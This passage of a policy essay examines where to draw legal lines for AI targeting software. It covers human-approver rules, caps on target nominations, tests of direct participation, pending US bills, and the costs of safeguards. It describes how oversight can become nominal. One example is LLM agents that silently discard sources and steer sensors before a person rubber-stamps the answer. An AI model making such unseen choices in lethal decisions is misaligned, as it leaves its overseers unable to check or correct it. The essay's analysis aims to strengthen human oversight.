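In El Salvador, the limit of 55 advisers came to depend on which soldiers were counted, and a cap on target nominations would similarly depend on what counts as one target. A staff could enter a compound of fourteen buildings as a single target. Counting each point that a weapon will hit as a separate target would make this harder. A cap also gives the program's ranking more influence. If the program finds 3,000 candidates and forwards only 192, nobody may ever look at the rest. Commanders might also treat the cap as a quota to fill.

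### A required approver

Under the *HALO Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Adam Schiff, a "designated commander" would keep ultimate authority over any use of force with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons that use AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon.

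This requirement would make it clear who is responsible for an attack. But the highest-ranking officer with authority over a type of drone may be a general who has hundreds of them and cannot look at each target. He would have to delegate the decision or approve attacks in general terms. The requirement covers weapons, so software at a headquarters that only ranks buildings as targets might escape it.

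The Vietnamese passengers required on Farm Gate flights showed how little a person's presence can mean, and an army could meet a human-control rule in the same way by putting a junior officer beside the approval button. Just Security finds that nearly all the 2026 Senate bills on military AI call for some form of human control, but none fully defines it. Senator Mark Kelly's bill comes closest because it would require commanders or operators to understand the context in which a weapon operates. That is a better test than presence because it depends on what the person knows. Tsotniashvili, an expert, told Small Wars Journal that unless lawmakers also add ways to hold people accountable, the provision in the 2027 defence bill may preserve only the appearance of human control.

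### Outputs for a particular attack

A rule modelled on the ICRC's test of direct causation would let a program map the enemy's rocket supply but not help with a specific attack, for example by supplying the coordinates of a warehouse that aircraft will bomb tonight. It would also bar a shaded map or a ranked list if staff used either to plan tonight's strikes.

An army could get round a rule about directness by doing the work earlier. In peacetime, a program could label 4,000 buildings in a neighbouring country as military or civilian, with no attack planned. When war came, staff could choose targets from that database without running the program again. The school in Minab was wrongly labelled in an old record of this kind, though people rather than AI had failed to correct it, and the rule would not have applied to that error.

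The test suits people better than software because it protects munitions workers and scientists from attack. Software needs no such protection, so there is no reason to overlook a program's error just because it occurred long before the attack.

### What changes when the adviser is software

Most adviser rules were meant to keep a country from being drawn into a war and losing soldiers there. Software at a headquarters doesn't create that risk, because it can't be killed and doesn't need troops to rescue it. Limits on targeting software are meant to ensure that someone makes a sound judgment before an attack and answers for it afterwards. The relative success of the limit in El Salvador is therefore poor evidence for a cap on target nominations. That limit worked partly because there were no spare Americans to take over the fighting, whereas a cap on nominations would have to work by giving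 reviewers more time, which they might not use.

An adviser can refuse to help with an attack he thinks is unlawful, and his superiors can punish him if he breaks the rules. When the American ambassador sent a lieutenant colonel home from El Salvador for carrying a rifle, every other adviser could learn from the punishment. An army can withdraw a faulty program, but doing so does not punish the people who built it or relied on it. Developers can train a model to refuse certain tasks, though the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests a government may respond by buying from another supplier.

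Copying can also spread a mistake more widely. Fifty-five trainers would make different errors in different places, whereas a model installed at thirty headquarters could mislabel the same kind of building at all of them on the same day. The model may also err unpredictably. According to Oliverio, Joseph Chapa told the September hearing in Congress that small changes in the input can produce substantially different outputs. A commander therefore can't assume that a model that is right about one warehouse will be right about the one next door.

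Posting a human adviser to a ministry keeps him away from a battalion, but software can work in both places at once. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which calls for using AI agents in tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Software is easier to govern than people in some respects. An army can test a program on thousands of old cases before using it, which it cannot do with a new lieutenant. A complete automatic log would also have made it harder to protect a career by hiding the fight at the Lempa River.

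These differences matter little to a test based on function. If six grid references reach a rocket battery, the strike is the same whether a sergeant or a program worked them out. The ICRC's examples of direct participation describe kinds of work, such as identifying targets for an attack. A government can classify a program's work the same way without deciding whether the program understands or intends anything.

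This is a good reply about classification, but it doesn't solve enforcement. A court martial can try a captain who coordinates an attack when his orders forbid him to. A rule for software has to specify in advance who will be held responsible, such as the officer who gave the program the task.

Davidovic raises a harder problem with agents built on language models, which plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Their important work may be difficult to see. In one of her examples, a commander says in plain language that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks which one. An agent could direct more sensors at the trucks, choose which readings to trust, and search all the sensor data for clues, such as a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing. A person might approve the final answer without having taken part in any of these choices. Davidovic concludes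 that human judgment has too little effect on this part of the work when such agents do it, and that armies can't justify using them for data fusion and battle management where lives are at stake. She concedes that it is unclear how far armies have got with them.

Commanders have always relied on staff choices they did not see, but they can question an analyst about her choices, and her colleagues may already have challenged them. A functional rule for agents would have to cover their intermediate steps as well as their answers. For example, it could require a person's approval before an agent discards a source that contradicts the others.

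### One tool on Monday and Friday

Suppose a theatre commander, who runs a whole campaign, has one AI tool with one model and one store of data. On Monday he asks how to end the rocket fire on a port within a month. The tool describes the enemy's supply routes, marks forty buildings as likely rocket stores and recommends attacking the stores rather than the launchers. On Friday a targeting cell in the same headquarters asks which of those buildings to bomb that night. The tool ranks twelve of them, with a warehouse first, and gives their coordinates, and the approving officer has ninety seconds to review each.

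| Test | Monday's briefing | Friday's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **Function** | Allowed, unless the forty labels already count as target recommendations | Barred, if the army bars target recommendations |
| **Place** | Allowed at a theatre headquarters | Allowed, because the headquarters and network are the same |
| **Number** | No nominations to count | Twelve nominations count towards the cap |
| **Required approver** | The commander chooses the plan | An officer approves each building, however briefly |
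| **Directness** | No particular attack | Part of that night's attacks |
| **Ability to refuse** | The right, the time and, if the staff have other sources, the grounds | The right, but little time and perhaps no separate evidence |

The software is the same on Monday and Friday, so a rule that classifies products as advisers or controllers cannot separate the two uses. The HALO Act would require a new review when an AI capability is significantly modified, but nobody modified this software between the two days. A change in use is a better trigger for review. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) describe how operators experimenting with Project Maven turned a video analysis tool into a targeting tool. They call this "intention creep" and argue that a system may need a new legal review after such a change in function.

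The army could therefore treat the tool as an adviser on Monday and apply stricter rules once anyone asks it to pick a building to attack. But Friday's list came from Monday's forty labels. If the tool mistook a grain store for a rocket store on Monday, nobody had much reason to check, because one wrong label in forty would hardly have changed the campaign plan. By Friday the label had been on the commander's map for four days, and officers may have begun to treat it as established. The stricter rules would have to require a new check of the label, and the reviewer would need to see when the tool produced it and from what evidence.

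### Proposals for a better line

The most workable line would separate outputs by function, with those that describe a war or compare plans on one side and those that staff use to choose a particular person or place to attack on the other. It would apply at every headquarters and to every product. Several current proposals concern safeguards for software that crosses this line, and the costs of those safeguards depend on the number of targets. The estimates below assume 200 targets a day.

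The most valuable safeguard is evidence that doesn't come from the program. The House bill on autonomous weapons from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett would require a non-AI source for AI-generated targets, but only for five years, Axios reports. If an analyst needs twenty minutes to find and read a recent image, 200 checks would take about 67 hours, or one shift for nine analysts. That is a small amount of work for planned strikes, but for a launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, the force would need a quicker source, such as a drone operator's own view of it. The five-year limit is hard to justify because reviewers may pay less attention as a program becomes more accurate, so they could need separate evidence just as much after it expires.

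Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the person who approves a target to have enough time and information to exercise real judgment. A law would have to define "enough time" as a number. Ten minutes per target would come to about 33 hours of work a day. A required review time is easy to enforce, but an officer can wait it out without reading anything. Greipl expects time limits to help but doubts they will be enough, because a reviewer may share the assumptions built into the software. Her example is a system that looks for threats in the way people walk and mistakes a disabled civilian for a threat. A reviewer who also finds the walk suspicious may only become more certain after watching for ten minutes.

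Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would save time by concentrating further human review on uncertain or anomalous outputs. It would also require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions". If the program flagged 5 per cent of its 200 daily nominations, only ten targets would wait for review. This would add little delay, but it would help only when the program marks its output as uncertain. If a model labelled irrigation pipes as rocket tubes with high confidence, the error would not be sent for review.

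Written reasons have wide support. The HALO Act would require records of how people made decisions and selected targets. Guyot and Moyes want states to make AI targeting traceable, and Assaad and Dorsey want developers to design for auditing from the start. At two minutes per target, writing the reasons would take less than seven hours a day in total. The records should include the officer's reason and the outside evidence for it, because Chapa warns that nobody may be able to reconstruct how a complex system reached its recommendation.

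Somebody also has to read the records. In May the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost or reassigned staff and that funding for its data platform had ended. The senior committee in charge had stopped meeting. Under these conditions, a log would be of little use until investigators read it after a disaster.

Monitoring how often reviewers refuse targets would take almost no time, since the software can count refusals. A low refusal rate could come from good software or inattentive reviewers, so the figure is useful only alongside a tested error rate. If tests suggest that 10 per cent of nominations are wrong, about 20 of the day's 200 should be, and reviewers who refuse only two have let through at least 18 or so that are wrong. Slotkin's bill could help to supply the error rate, since it would require proof that AI systems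 used in applying force make no more errors than trained people. Support for monitoring refusals is harder to find. The nearest measure may be the House defence bill's programme for reporting AI incidents. The bill passed by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. An attempt to open debate on the Senate's version had failed eight days earlier.

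Of the proposals, keeping AI out of whole phases of targeting would give up the most military benefit. An army might use AI to study supply routes and assess damage but not to nominate targets, which is close to what Guyot and Moyes want for now. Software reportedly multiplied the number of targets that Israeli analysts could find in Gaza, so a ban could remove most of the speed gained from AI. The ban would also need to cover the labels that pass from one phase to the next.

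The Pentagon is moving the other way. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, told a Senate subcommittee in May that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", citing adversaries' capabilities and lessons from Iran. One of his examples was a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of its launch, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The interceptor is a strong case for automation but not an argument against the House bill, which exempts missile defence. It also doesn't show that an army needs to choose targets such as warehouses that quickly.

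A compromise would let software flag problems with targets but not propose them. People would make the case for striking each building, and the software would check it against recent images, public maps and the no-strike list. The targeting experts who spoke to Bloomberg favoured checks of this kind, though not necessarily a ban on software nominating targets. The army would keep the fastest checks but fill its target lists more slowly. It would also miss some genuine targets that analysts overlooked, including launchers that might fire that night. These losses seem most acceptable for lists of named people, because the officer who approves a name is least able to see for himself that the program is wrong.
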